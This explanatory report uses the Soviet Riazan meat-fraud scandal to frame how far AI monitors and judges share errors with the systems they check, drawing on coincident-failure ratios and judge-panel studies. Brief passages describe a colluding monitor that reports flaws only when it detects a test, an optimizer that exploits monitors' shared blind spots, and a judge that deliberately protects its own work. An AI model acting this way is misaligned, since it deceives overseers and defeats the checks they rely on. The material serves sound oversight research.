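The best-known case is from Riazan, a farming region southeast of Moscow. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had promised that the country would produce as much meat per person as the United States, and he chose Riazan to lead the effort. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) reconstructs what happened from party archives.

At the end of 1958, Riazan's party organisation promised 75,000 tons of meat for 1959, up from 48,400 tons in 1958. Three days later an official arrived from Moscow with a request, supposedly from Khrushchev, to double the promise to 150,000 tons. The region's party leader, Aleksei Larionov, agreed. In December 1959 he announced that Riazan had reached the target, and national newspapers celebrated on their front pages.

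Investigators sent the following year found that the region had produced only about 60,000 tons. Their estimates, in the table, account for nearly all the reported total.

| What Riazan counted as its meat in 1959 | Tons |
|---|---|
| Meat the region had produced | about 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought on other markets | 39,500 |
| Cattle counted now for later delivery | 31,200 |
| Sales that existed only on paper | 16,800 |

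Riazan's agents bought meat in neighbouring regions and even in Moscow shops. This was legal, but it added no meat to the country's supply. A rule also let farms count thin cattle towards the plan and keep them for fattening. Officials used it to count some animals twice and to invent others. Paper sales were the most dangerous method because they were outright fraud. Cooperatives sold meat back to the farms, which submitted it to the state again as new, and false receipts covered meat that did not exist. Farms, shops, procurement agencies and accountants all had to take part. Gorlizki thinks the investigators' estimate for these sales is probably too low.

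Gorlizki argues that pressure alone would not have led so many people to take this risk. Larionov had spent a decade promoting and protecting a circle of district party leaders, who trusted one another to keep quiet. Members of that circle ran all five of the districts with the most paper sales.

To test the idea, Gorlizki compares Riazan with Kirov, a similar region whose leader, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, pushed just as hard for meat. Pcheliakov bullied his subordinates and constantly dismissed them, replacing 40 district party leaders in 1954 and 1955 in a region with 42 districts. In 1959 Kirov's fictitious sales came to less than 1,000 tons, and its cattle for later delivery came to 3,100 tons, a tenth of Riazan's. Kirov's officials also began investigating pripiski themselves before Moscow noticed. Two regions can't prove the theory, and Pcheliakov's methods are not a good model for getting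 honest statistics. But the comparison suggests that high targets produce much more fraud when the people who must cover for one another have worked together for years.

Riazan's fraud unravelled during 1960, and Larionov killed himself that September. The campaign left the region's collective farms with almost 350 million roubles of debt. The party expelled five leading officials, but nobody in Riazan faced criminal charges.

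### The checks that existed

At the time of the Riazan campaign, the Soviet statistical office was separate from Gosplan, the planning agency. Grossman (1960), in *Some Characteristics of the Statistical System*, explains that the two were separate in the 1920s, that Gosplan absorbed the statisticians in 1930, and that the government separated them again in 1948. After that, local statistical offices answered only to the central office. Grossman sees a dilemma behind these changes. Planners needed figures that matched their plans in every detail, which was a reason to keep statisticians close, but the statisticians also needed some distance to check on the planners.

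This separation was in the wrong place to stop pripiski, because the central office compiled its totals from reports that enterprises had filled in. Grossman writes that the totals were "largely declared by parties who have a vested interest in them", and he calls this perhaps the system's greatest defect. African education ministries had a similar problem when they added up the enrollment figures that schools sent in. The Soviet office also required enterprises to report very quickly, and Grossman suspects that it cared about promptness partly because lateness is easier to spot than a false figure.

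Where Soviet statisticians did collect information themselves, they sometimes acted as inspectors too. In *The Mathematical-Statistical Methodology of the Contemporary Soviet Family Budget Survey*, Shenfield (1984) retells a published story in which a family asked an interviewer to check their collective farm's accounts. She found that the farm had paid them 132 roubles instead of 71, and the extra money was returned. Shenfield suspects that the story may be an instructional fable, but considers it typical of a system that mixed statistics with supervision and discipline. A family that heard it would have had good reason not to mention extra income to an interviewer.

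Gorlizki reports that in October 1959 the deputy head of the Russian republic's statistical office became suspicious because Riazan had delivered about 26,000 tons of meat in under ten days. Two officials went to investigate, but the office recalled them when Larionov demanded it. When another statistical inspector found irregularities in one of the region's districts, Larionov had the inspector fired. The Ministry of Agriculture had already found faked receipts that spring, but Larionov and his colleagues went to Moscow and got that investigation stopped too.

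The inspectors had a separate employer, but the man they were inspecting could still end their inspection or their careers because he had powerful friends in Moscow, some of whom also needed the campaign to succeed. Khrushchev had publicly praised Riazan's promise and would look foolish if it failed.

Informants were in an even weaker position. In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked for a district procurement office, wrote to Khrushchev and the party's control commission that village shops and farms had exchanged papers and registered large sales in a few days. He asked where the meat was. The district's party leader called a meeting at which 13 speakers attacked Evtiukhin as a drunkard and demanded his expulsion from the party. More than 60 local dignitaries then signed a denial of his claims, and he backed down. Averkii Aristov, a senior official in Moscow, later defended his inaction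 by citing a similar letter from another district. "How could we not believe, when so many comrades had signed?" he asked. The signatures were weak evidence because the signatories depended on the same local leaders.

The control commission was further from the fraud, but it tended to forgive the offenders it caught. According to Harrison, four out of five proven cases ended with a transfer to another post or something milder, and investigators considered prosecution in only about one case in seven. He found no relation between the size of a fraud and the punishment. The courts were much harsher during the brief crackdown of 1946 and 1947, when they sentenced four people to death.

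Harrison suggests that leniency made political sense. Experienced managers were scarce, and investigators often could not tell whether a manager had lied for personal gain or to meet an impossible plan. Punishing a manager might also mean admitting that the plan was wrong. The investigators earned no bonus from the factory's output, but they worked for a party that needed its managers and did not want to admit mistakes, which weakened their incentive independence. In 1961 the commission apologised for not paying enough attention to warnings it had received about fraud in agriculture.

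### How distorted were the statistics?

Some economists who studied the Soviet Union thought pripiski did limited damage to the national figures. In 1956 Alec Nove proposed what he called the law of "equal cheating". He argued that managers probably exaggerated as much in one year as in the next, so the reported level of output might be too high but its growth rate would be about right. Suppose true output rises from 100 to 110 and managers add 5 per cent in both years. The reports will show 105 and then 115.5, which is the same 10 per cent growth.

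Emigrants who had worked in the Soviet economy also said that small exaggerations were common but large frauds were rare because they were too dangerous. "Everyone is checking up all the time," a former ministry official told interviewers. Harrison points out that the authorities let only low-ranking staff emigrate and that many of them knew about fraud only at second hand. Still, their account is compatible with his files. A country with tens of thousands of enterprises could have had a great many small frauds and a few hundred large ones, and officials in Moscow would be more likely to hear about the large ones.

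Grossman also saw strengths in the figures for physical output, such as tons of coal or metres of cloth. Nearly every industrial enterprise reported, most of them continuously, and they counted the product itself instead of estimating it from hours worked or materials used. By the late 1950s their definitions were largely uniform. Fear of punishment and institutional checks also limited how far managers could exaggerate. But common definitions and full coverage mainly prevent honest mistakes, and would not have exposed the Ovruch potatoes, for which both sides had the correct paperwork.

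Harrison's files are evidence against Nove's law. The number of party investigations peaked three times, during the war, near the end of Stalin's rule and in 1960. Harrison concludes that cheating itself rose and fell, because each additional case in a year went with an increase of more than 10 per cent in the value of the frauds. If investigators had only been looking harder, they should have found more petty offences, and the average fraud should have been smaller. This conclusion is less secure than his account of how the frauds worked, because the number of cases is small and the commission could have changed how it selected them.

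Even so, Harrison doesn't think pripiski greatly distorted Soviet growth over the long run. Small frauds were probably common throughout, and their effect on growth would largely cancel out. A factory that borrowed output from October to meet its September plan had less to report in October. Officials were also supposed to correct the figures when they discovered a large fraud, and published meat output for 1960 and 1961 was slightly lower than for 1959. But the government wanted to forget the Riazan affair, and it never revised statistics it had already published. The Soviet growth rate for a whole decade is therefore more reliable than the figure for a single year such as 1959.

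## How can a monitor's independence be measured?

In Riazan, knowing who could get whom dismissed would have been enough to predict that the inspectors would struggle. We can learn a good deal about organisational and incentive independence from reporting lines and pay, but to find out whether a monitor makes the same mistakes as the system it checks, we have to compare their errors case by case. The mathematics for this comes from engineers in the 1980s who wanted to know how much safer several programs are than one.

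### Why separate work produces shared failures

Safety engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, then choose the output by vote. If each of two programs fails on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this calculation usually underestimates how often both programs fail, even if the teams never speak to each other.

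The reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Most programs that handle dates get an ordinary Tuesday right, but many programmers forget that 1900 was not a leap year. If one program fails on an unknown input, that input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another. Someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the results were independent, both would land tails in 25 per cent of trials. The true figure is 26 per cent, the average of 16 per cent under the first condition and 36 per cent under the second. Neither coin affects the other, so the extra percentage point comes from the changing condition. Similarly, two programs from the same population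 of programmers fail independently on average only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the probability that both fail is higher than independence would imply, and the difference equals the variance of the difficulty, a measure of how widely the chance of failure differs from input to input.

When failures are rare, even a small excess of shared failures over what independence predicts matters a great deal. Eckhardt and Lee made up a distribution of input difficulty in which the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five such programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because some inputs were harder than others, it took 17 programs to do as well.

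Those figures are illustrative, but the 27 separately written programs in the experiment that Ghanem cites did fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which repeated the experiment with AI-written programs, reports 429 coincident failures where independence predicted about 115. Shared failures reduced the value of checking one program against others but did not remove it. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that, across a million test cases, majority votes among three of the original 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs.

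### The coincident-failure ratio

Ghanem adapts the model to an AI system that builds something and a monitor that checks it. They do different jobs, so each case has two difficulties: the chance that the builder produces a flaw, and the chance that the monitor misses the flaw if there is one. Averaged over all cases, these are the builder's flaw rate and the monitor's miss rate. Then:

chance of an escaped flaw = flaw rate × miss rate + covariance

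The covariance is positive if the monitor tends to do worse than usual on the same cases as the builder, and negative if each tends to do better than usual where the other does worse. Ghanem expects it to be positive when the builder and monitor share training data or a base model, because a model that tends to introduce a certain flaw probably doesn't recognise it as a flaw.

Suppose a builder handles 10,000 cases, of which 90 per cent are easy and 10 per cent are hard. Its work is flawed in 2 per cent of the easy cases, and the monitor misses 5 per cent of those flaws. In the hard cases, its work is flawed 30 per cent of the time, and the monitor misses 60 per cent of the flaws.

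| Cases | Number | Builder's flaws | Flaws the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 180 | 9 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 300 | 180 |
| All | 10,000 | 480 | 189 |

The average flaw rate is 4.8 per cent, and the average miss rate is 10.5 per cent (nine-tenths of 5 plus one-tenth of 60). Multiplying them gives 0.504 per cent, so about 50 flaws would escape if the failures were independent. The actual number is 189, or 1.89 per cent of cases, and the covariance accounts for the difference. The coincident-failure ratio is the actual rate divided by the rate expected under independence, in this case 3.75. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a ratio below 1 means that fewer flaws escape than would under independence.

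The high ratio does not prove that the two models share training. Among the hard cases, 30 per cent times 60 per cent correctly predicts the 180 escaped flaws, so the ratio is 1, as it is among the easy cases. All of the dependence in this example arises because both models do worse on the same cases. Ghanem recommends reporting the ratio separately for each type of flaw, which would reveal this if the types matched the split between hard and easy cases.

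A company that relied on the 10.5 per cent figure here would underestimate the number of escaped flaws by a factor of almost four. But a monitor that missed half of all flaws, regardless of the case, would have a ratio of 1 and let through 240 flaws instead of 189.

### Estimating the ratio from planted flaws

Nobody can observe a case's difficulty directly, so Ghanem's method compares how often the monitor misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws that someone else planted. In the example, the monitor misses 189 of the builder's 480 flaws (39.4 per cent) and would miss 10.5 per cent of flaws planted evenly across the cases. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 3.75 again. The test set should also contain matching cases without flaws, because a monitor that flagged everything would miss no flaws but be useless.

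The measured ratio depends on where testers plant the flaws. If they put them all in easy cases, the monitor would miss 5 per cent of them, and the ratio would appear to be 7.9. If they put half in hard cases, the same monitor would miss 32.5 per cent, and the ratio would appear to be only 1.2, even with the same builder. For a meaningful estimate, testers have to plant flaws in roughly the mix of cases that the monitor handles in real use, and they may not know that mix.

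The builder's own flaws are harder to count, because someone has to find them first. Suppose people discover only 69 of the 189 flaws the monitor missed. They will then know of 360 flaws and conclude that the monitor missed 19 per cent of them, which gives a ratio of 1.8 instead of 3.75. If they search using similar AI models, they may well overlook the same flaws as the monitor. The estimated ratio could therefore be much too low when the shared blind spot is large.

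Chance adds further uncertainty. In a test with 1,000 cases, the builder would make about 48 flaws, and the monitor would miss about 19 of them. Even if the testers knew the miss rate on planted flaws exactly, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 2.5 to 5. A better builder makes fewer flaws, so the testers need more cases.

A ratio measured on one set of cases may not hold on another. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) used data from students who looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway signalling programs, some by reading the code and others by testing it. Its model is the same, except that it compares two checkers instead of a builder and a monitor.

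In the first program, the students' miss rates implied that a reader and a tester would both miss 19.9 per cent of faults, close to the 19.4 per cent expected if their misses were independent. In the second, they would both miss 17.9 per cent, lower than the 21.7 per cent expected under independence. One reason for such a result is that readers and testers tended to miss different faults. Across both programs, readers missed 70 per cent of the faults in one part of the signalling logic, while testers missed only 29 per cent. Readers missed 33 per cent of all other faults, and testers missed 55 per cent.

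Each program had only eight faults, so the difference between the programs could be an accident of which faults the researchers chose. Small test sets carry this risk, and Littlewood and colleagues also caution that such estimates predict results only for similar programs. In AI systems, the monitor and the model it monitors also change, and Ghanem advises measuring the ratio again whenever a company updates or replaces either one.

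### How many judges is a panel worth?

A company might respond to shared mistakes by adding more judges, but the extra judges may make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures this problem with a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys. A pollster learns less from ten members of one family than from ten strangers, because relatives tend to give similar answers.

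The formula requires the average error correlation. Kohli scores each judge 1 on every item it gets wrong and 0 on every other item, then calculates the correlation between each pair of judges' scores. The correlation is 0 if two judges err together as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. For example, two judges who are each wrong on 20 per cent of items would both be wrong on 4 per cent by chance. If they are both wrong on 8 per cent, their error correlation is 0.25.

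For a panel of n judges, the formula is:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

Averaging the scores of n independent judges reduces the variance of their error to 1/n of a single judge's. If their errors are correlated, the variance falls less, and the panel's effective number of judges is the number of independent judges that would reduce it by the same amount. With an average error correlation of 0.25, ten judges count as about 3.1 independent judges, twenty as 3.5 and a hundred as 3.9. The effective number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 4 in this case.

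Kohli notes that the formula assumes roughly equal correlations between all pairs. If a panel has nine identical judges and one who is independent of them, the average correlation is 0.8 and the formula gives 1.2 judges. That number is reasonable if every judge has one vote, since the nine identical judges will always outvote the other one. But the panel contains two separate opinions, and a company that noticed this could give the two opinions equal weight.

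The effective number also doesn't determine whether a panel is more accurate than its members. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, 21 judge configurations counted as only about 2.6 judges, yet the panel beat each of them. But Eckhardt and Lee show that voting increases errors on inputs that most voters get wrong. If nine judges each independently have a 60 per cent chance of error on a certain kind of case, the majority will be wrong about 73 per cent of the time.

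Ghanem uses the Greek letter rho for the coincident-failure ratio, while SynthAVE uses it for the average error correlation. A rho of 1 therefore means independent errors in Ghanem's paper and identical errors in SynthAVE.

### Comparing two models' answers

Companies often lack a good set of planted flaws, but they can usually find two models' answers to the same exam questions. Counting how often the models agree would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of similarity that corrects for this.

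Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of a set of true-or-false questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 81 per cent of the questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they would agree on 82 per cent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, their agreement is halfway between chance (82 per cent) and complete agreement (100 per cent), so their chance-adjusted similarity is 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a negative score means they agree less often.

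Older measures of this kind looked only at whether each answer was right or wrong. The measure from Goel and colleagues also looks at which wrong option each model picks, so two wrong answers raise the score only if they are the same. It also uses the probability each model gives to each option, which distinguishes a model that barely prefers an answer from one that is almost certain of it.

This evidence about monitoring is indirect because it compares two models doing the same task, whereas a monitor may be able to recognise a bad answer to a question it could not have answered itself. Goel and colleagues also had to limit their measurements to multiple-choice questions, which are very different from the long transcripts a monitor reads. A high similarity score is a good reason to test a pair of models for shared blind spots, but it can't replace the test.

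### Inability and intent

None of these measures shows why a monitor missed a flaw, so a blind spot and collusion can produce the same coincident-failure ratio.

When a monitor misses a builder's flaws, testers can rule out some explanations by planting flaws that closely match the builder's in type and difficulty. If the monitor catches the planted flaws but misses the builder's, difficulty is not the reason. The monitor could still be protecting the builder, or it could just be less suspicious of work in a familiar style.

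A colluding monitor that can tell a test from real work could earn a good score by reporting every flaw in the test and staying silent afterwards. Ghanem does not discuss monitors that miss flaws on purpose, but warns that an adversary who learns a test set's contents can prepare for it, and recommends keeping the set secret and changing it regularly. These precautions would not help if the monitor could recognise planted flaws because they look artificial. To distinguish collusion from a blind spot, investigators need evidence of whether the monitor detected the flaw, such as a chain of thought that identifies it before the monitor approves the work.

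## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Studies of exam answers, judgements, computer programs and forecasts have all found that AI models share mistakes more often than they would by chance. It is less clear how much of this overlap would weaken a monitor, because some of it comes from disputed answers or ambiguous questions.

### Exam questions

Goel and colleagues applied their chance-adjusted similarity score to the public exam results of 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group. They left out pairs from the same developer, since one might be a modified copy of the other. More accurate models were more similar to one another, including within individual subjects. Goel and colleagues conclude that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

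*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examines how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This matters when one model judges another, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model will accept its wrong answer, while one that makes a different mistake will still reject it.

Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a set of tests run by Stanford University. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. On average, they did so 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also compared the answers of another 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of these questions had nine wrong options, and when two models were both wrong they agreed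 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because exam writers include wrong options that look plausible, and two models could both pick one without having anything else in common. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the figures, because the study would count a shared error when two models gave the same correct answer. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and similarity.

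Comparisons between pairs of models are more informative, because every pair on a leaderboard faced the same questions. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than company. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models, even if they came from different companies.

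Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Some judges inflated the scores of models from their own company even more. The judges also underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. This is a crude form of judging, since a real judge does more than compare an answer with its own.

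The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. If the trend has continued, newer models share even more of their mistakes, but we can't tell from either study whether it has.

### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli tested nine models as judges, two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the MNLI and SNLI datasets, the judges read a pair of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations for a situation. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three datasets, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. In RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two AI answers, and the dataset supplied the correct choice.

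Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset and took a majority vote of the nine judges. The last column of the table comes from a simulation of nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors.

| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
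| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel of nine judges did worse than its best member on three datasets and about as well on MNLI. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer on MNLI, it was wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02 per cent expected under independence.

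For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its accuracy was about average. Its errors often coincided with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, so its vote tended to reinforce their mistakes. Kohli also tried giving the better judges more weight, but the reliable methods recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

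Comparing a panel with its best member is a demanding test, because identifying the best member requires a set of correct answers. The best judge also varied by dataset, with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B leading on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. The average judge got 67.5 per cent of MNLI items right, so picking a judge at random would, on average, give a score 4.5 points below the panel's. The panel therefore helped, but much less than nine independent judges would have.

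Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the labels barely changed these results. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, their errors became more correlated, and the effective number on MNLI fell to 1.94.

### How much comes from contested labels?

Kohli's method may count some defensible answers as errors. If 45 annotators choose one label and 40 choose another, the second label is a reasonable choice, but if nine judges all choose it, Kohli records nine errors.

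Kohli's figures for people give a rough idea of how much differences between items can lower a panel's effective number. Simulated panels of ten people, made by drawing ten labels for each item at random from the pooled annotations, had an effective number of 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. Because the labels were drawn at random, the drop from ten can't come from panel members sharing a faulty textbook or a habit of thought. It must come from the items themselves, because people depart from the most popular label more often on some items than on others.

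Working backwards from the effective number gives an error correlation for the simulated people of about 0.08 on MNLI, 0.12 on SNLI and 0.16 on AlphaNLI. The models' correlations were 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33. Contested labels might therefore account for about a fifth of the models' correlation on MNLI, a third on SNLI and half on AlphaNLI. These are rough estimates, because the items that divide people may not be the ones that divide models. The comparison also favours people, because the most popular human label is correct by definition, so a mistake that most people make never counts as an error.

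Other results suggest that contested labels are not the main explanation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. It was lowest on RewardBench, which doesn't rely on a vote among annotators. But the items that every judge got wrong do tend to be disputed. Of these 51 items, 36 came from the most disputed third of the dataset and five from the least disputed third. For 22 of the 51, no label had the support of half the annotators.

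### Programs written by coding agents

The 27 human-written programs that Ghanem cites came from an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986. Students at two universities each wrote their own program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the experiment with AI agents, using five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an initial set of 200 tests. Those 48 programs then ran on the same million random inputs.

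There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, nearly four times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much too large, because a long, flat triangle fits inside a smaller circle than the one through its corners. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages. Of the 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and had both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

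Majority voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, compared with 131 for a majority vote among three. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed.

Voting worked because the failures were unevenly spread. Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, so any trio with at least two of them always had a correct majority. These trios make up 10,296 of those that never failed. One program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times, so much of the improvement from 387 to 131 came from outvoting that program.

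Voting was far less effective against shared mistakes. The worst trios failed on 419 inputs because at least two members were wrong on each. Error correlation measures how far shared failures exceed chance, but the value of a vote depends on how often the majority is wrong. The majority may rarely be wrong even when shared failures are several times more common than chance would predict.

This reassurance depends on the inputs being random. An optimizer that tries many approaches and keeps whatever gets past its monitors may find a shared blind spot and exploit it repeatedly. If nearly all the monitors on a panel have that blind spot, the panel would then give little protection, even if such cases are rare among random inputs.

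The improvement was about threefold, compared with the tenfold improvement that Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report for the human programs. A few very bad programs can greatly change either figure, so the difference is only weak evidence that the AI programs were less diverse.

### Forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the highest error correlation of all. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models were equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, though Kish's formula gives about 1.2.

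This correlation isn't comparable with Kohli's. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and always say about 50 per cent. Their errors will be close to −0.5 for every event that happened and 0.5 for every event that didn't, so the errors will be almost perfectly correlated. This happens because Spiro's method subtracts the same outcome from both forecasts, even though the forecasters share no misconception. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is only fair if those correlations were calculated in the same way.

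Kim and colleagues' third dataset has a similar weakness. Twenty models rated how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, and each model's error was the difference between its rating and a human's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. But both models' errors were measured against the same human rating, so an eccentric human rating would look like an error that the models shared.

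Spiro's evidence of a shared bias is more convincing. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by an average of 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. Some of the outcomes may also have been in the models' training data, since the forecasts were made after the events. When Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence, the correlation barely changed.

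### Does it help to use several vendors?

A company could try to avoid shared mistakes by choosing a monitor from a different developer. The studies suggest this helps, but often only slightly.

| Study and measure | Similar source | Different source |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: error correlation on MNLI | 0.44 (same developer) | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE*: error correlation | 0.53 (same model, different prompts) | 0.34 |
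| *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*: pairs that failed on identical inputs | 65% (same coding tool) | 55% |

Kohli's panel included only two pairs from the same developer, so that difference is uncertain. The three pairs with the most closely correlated errors each combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's correlation with Meta's Llama 4 Scout was only 0.16, so which two models are paired can matter more than whether they share a developer. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93, partly because the panel was smaller. But an average panel of seven judges had an effective number of 2.09, so selecting judges this way also increased the overlap.

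*SynthAVE* reports a larger difference, but it tested only one model from each of seven families, running each with three prompts to make 21 judge configurations. The correlation of 0.53 is therefore between runs of the same model with different prompts, and doesn't show how often two different models from one developer err together. The results are still useful for deciding whether to add models or prompts to a panel. Three models from different families with one prompt each were right 91.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 89.9 per cent for one model with three prompts.

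*SynthAVE* may also underestimate shared errors. For 88.9 per cent of the products, it accepted the original computer-generated label without expert review because a majority of the panel agreed with the label. If both were wrong, the mistake became the official answer, and any judge that disagreed was marked wrong. An expert who checked 400 of these products overturned 3 per cent of the labels. The rule also favours the panel over its individual members, which may explain part of the panel's lead of about three points over the best judge.

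Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms relied on a limited variety of models. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random to rank the same applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuitable, so not all of this agreement is error. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected would have received fewer than 20 independent judgements from the 20 firms.

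Jha found in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) that choosing monitors because they disagree with one another or have different ancestry does not necessarily improve detection either.

### Why do the mistakes overlap?

How a company can reduce shared mistakes depends on their cause. It can rewrite an ambiguous specification, but switching vendors won't help much if the task is hard for every available model.

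Eckhardt and Lee's model shows that difficulty alone can make unrelated systems fail together. But Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main cause. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items that people found about equally contentious. If that kind of difficulty had caused the judges' errors to overlap, the correlation between them should have remained, but it fell from 0.39 to 0.06. This test could still miss items that are obvious to people but hard for every model.

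The programming experiments give more support to the explanation that shared mistakes come from the difficulty of the problem. The human programs from 1986 also tended to fail together on geometric calculations. Some parts of the problem seem to be hard for anyone, although the agents could have learned the mistakes from code that people wrote.

Ambiguity in the specification played a smaller part. The introduction to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* attributes most errors to weaknesses in the specification, but the paper's detailed analysis doesn't really support this. It identifies a clear ambiguity in two of the program's 15 conditions, where the specification allowed two ways of comparing an angle with a limit that gave different answers in very close cases. The circle mistake was much more common, and it came from using the wrong calculation.

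Models may also learn the same misconceptions from the same text. Spiro compared the three models' average bias on five topics with that of human forecasts made before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The patterns were similar, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology, both the models and the people overestimated the chance of events by about 25 percentage points. The models may have learned this optimism from human writing, but five topics are too few to be confident.

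Initial training on large amounts of text probably doesn't fully explain why models make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that the link between capability and similarity of mistakes was stronger among models that had been further trained to follow instructions. They also studied models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual architecture, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse.

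Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, could make the two models' mistakes overlap especially closely. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, and on 99.87 per cent of those they chose the same wrong option. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the models are related. Distillation or a common base model could explain this, but outsiders can't tell which without knowing how the companies built the models.

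None of these studies can separate the causes properly. A study could do so by making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, then testing whether it became a better judge of their work. Goel and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

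## Do AI judges go easy on their own work?

A model may miss mistakes in its own work because of its blind spots, even if it isn't lenient. Many researchers suspect that models also somewhat favour their own work, judging their own mistakes less harshly than equally bad ones by another model.

Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug and a model then reviews the fix. The reviewer shows self-preference if it overrates the fix because the same model wrote it. Family preference is the same bias towards a related model's work, as when one OpenAI model overrates another's. A model with self-attribution bias rates a fix as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own earlier step than when a user pastes the identical fix into a new conversation.

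### The self-recognition hypothesis

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They tested models on summaries of news articles and found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them. If recognition is the cause, self-preference could be an early sign of something worse, because a model that can recognise its own work could deliberately protect it.

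Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri suggested a more ordinary cause in the same year. A language model's own text is unusually predictable to that model. If judges score predictable text higher, they will favour their own text even without recognising it.

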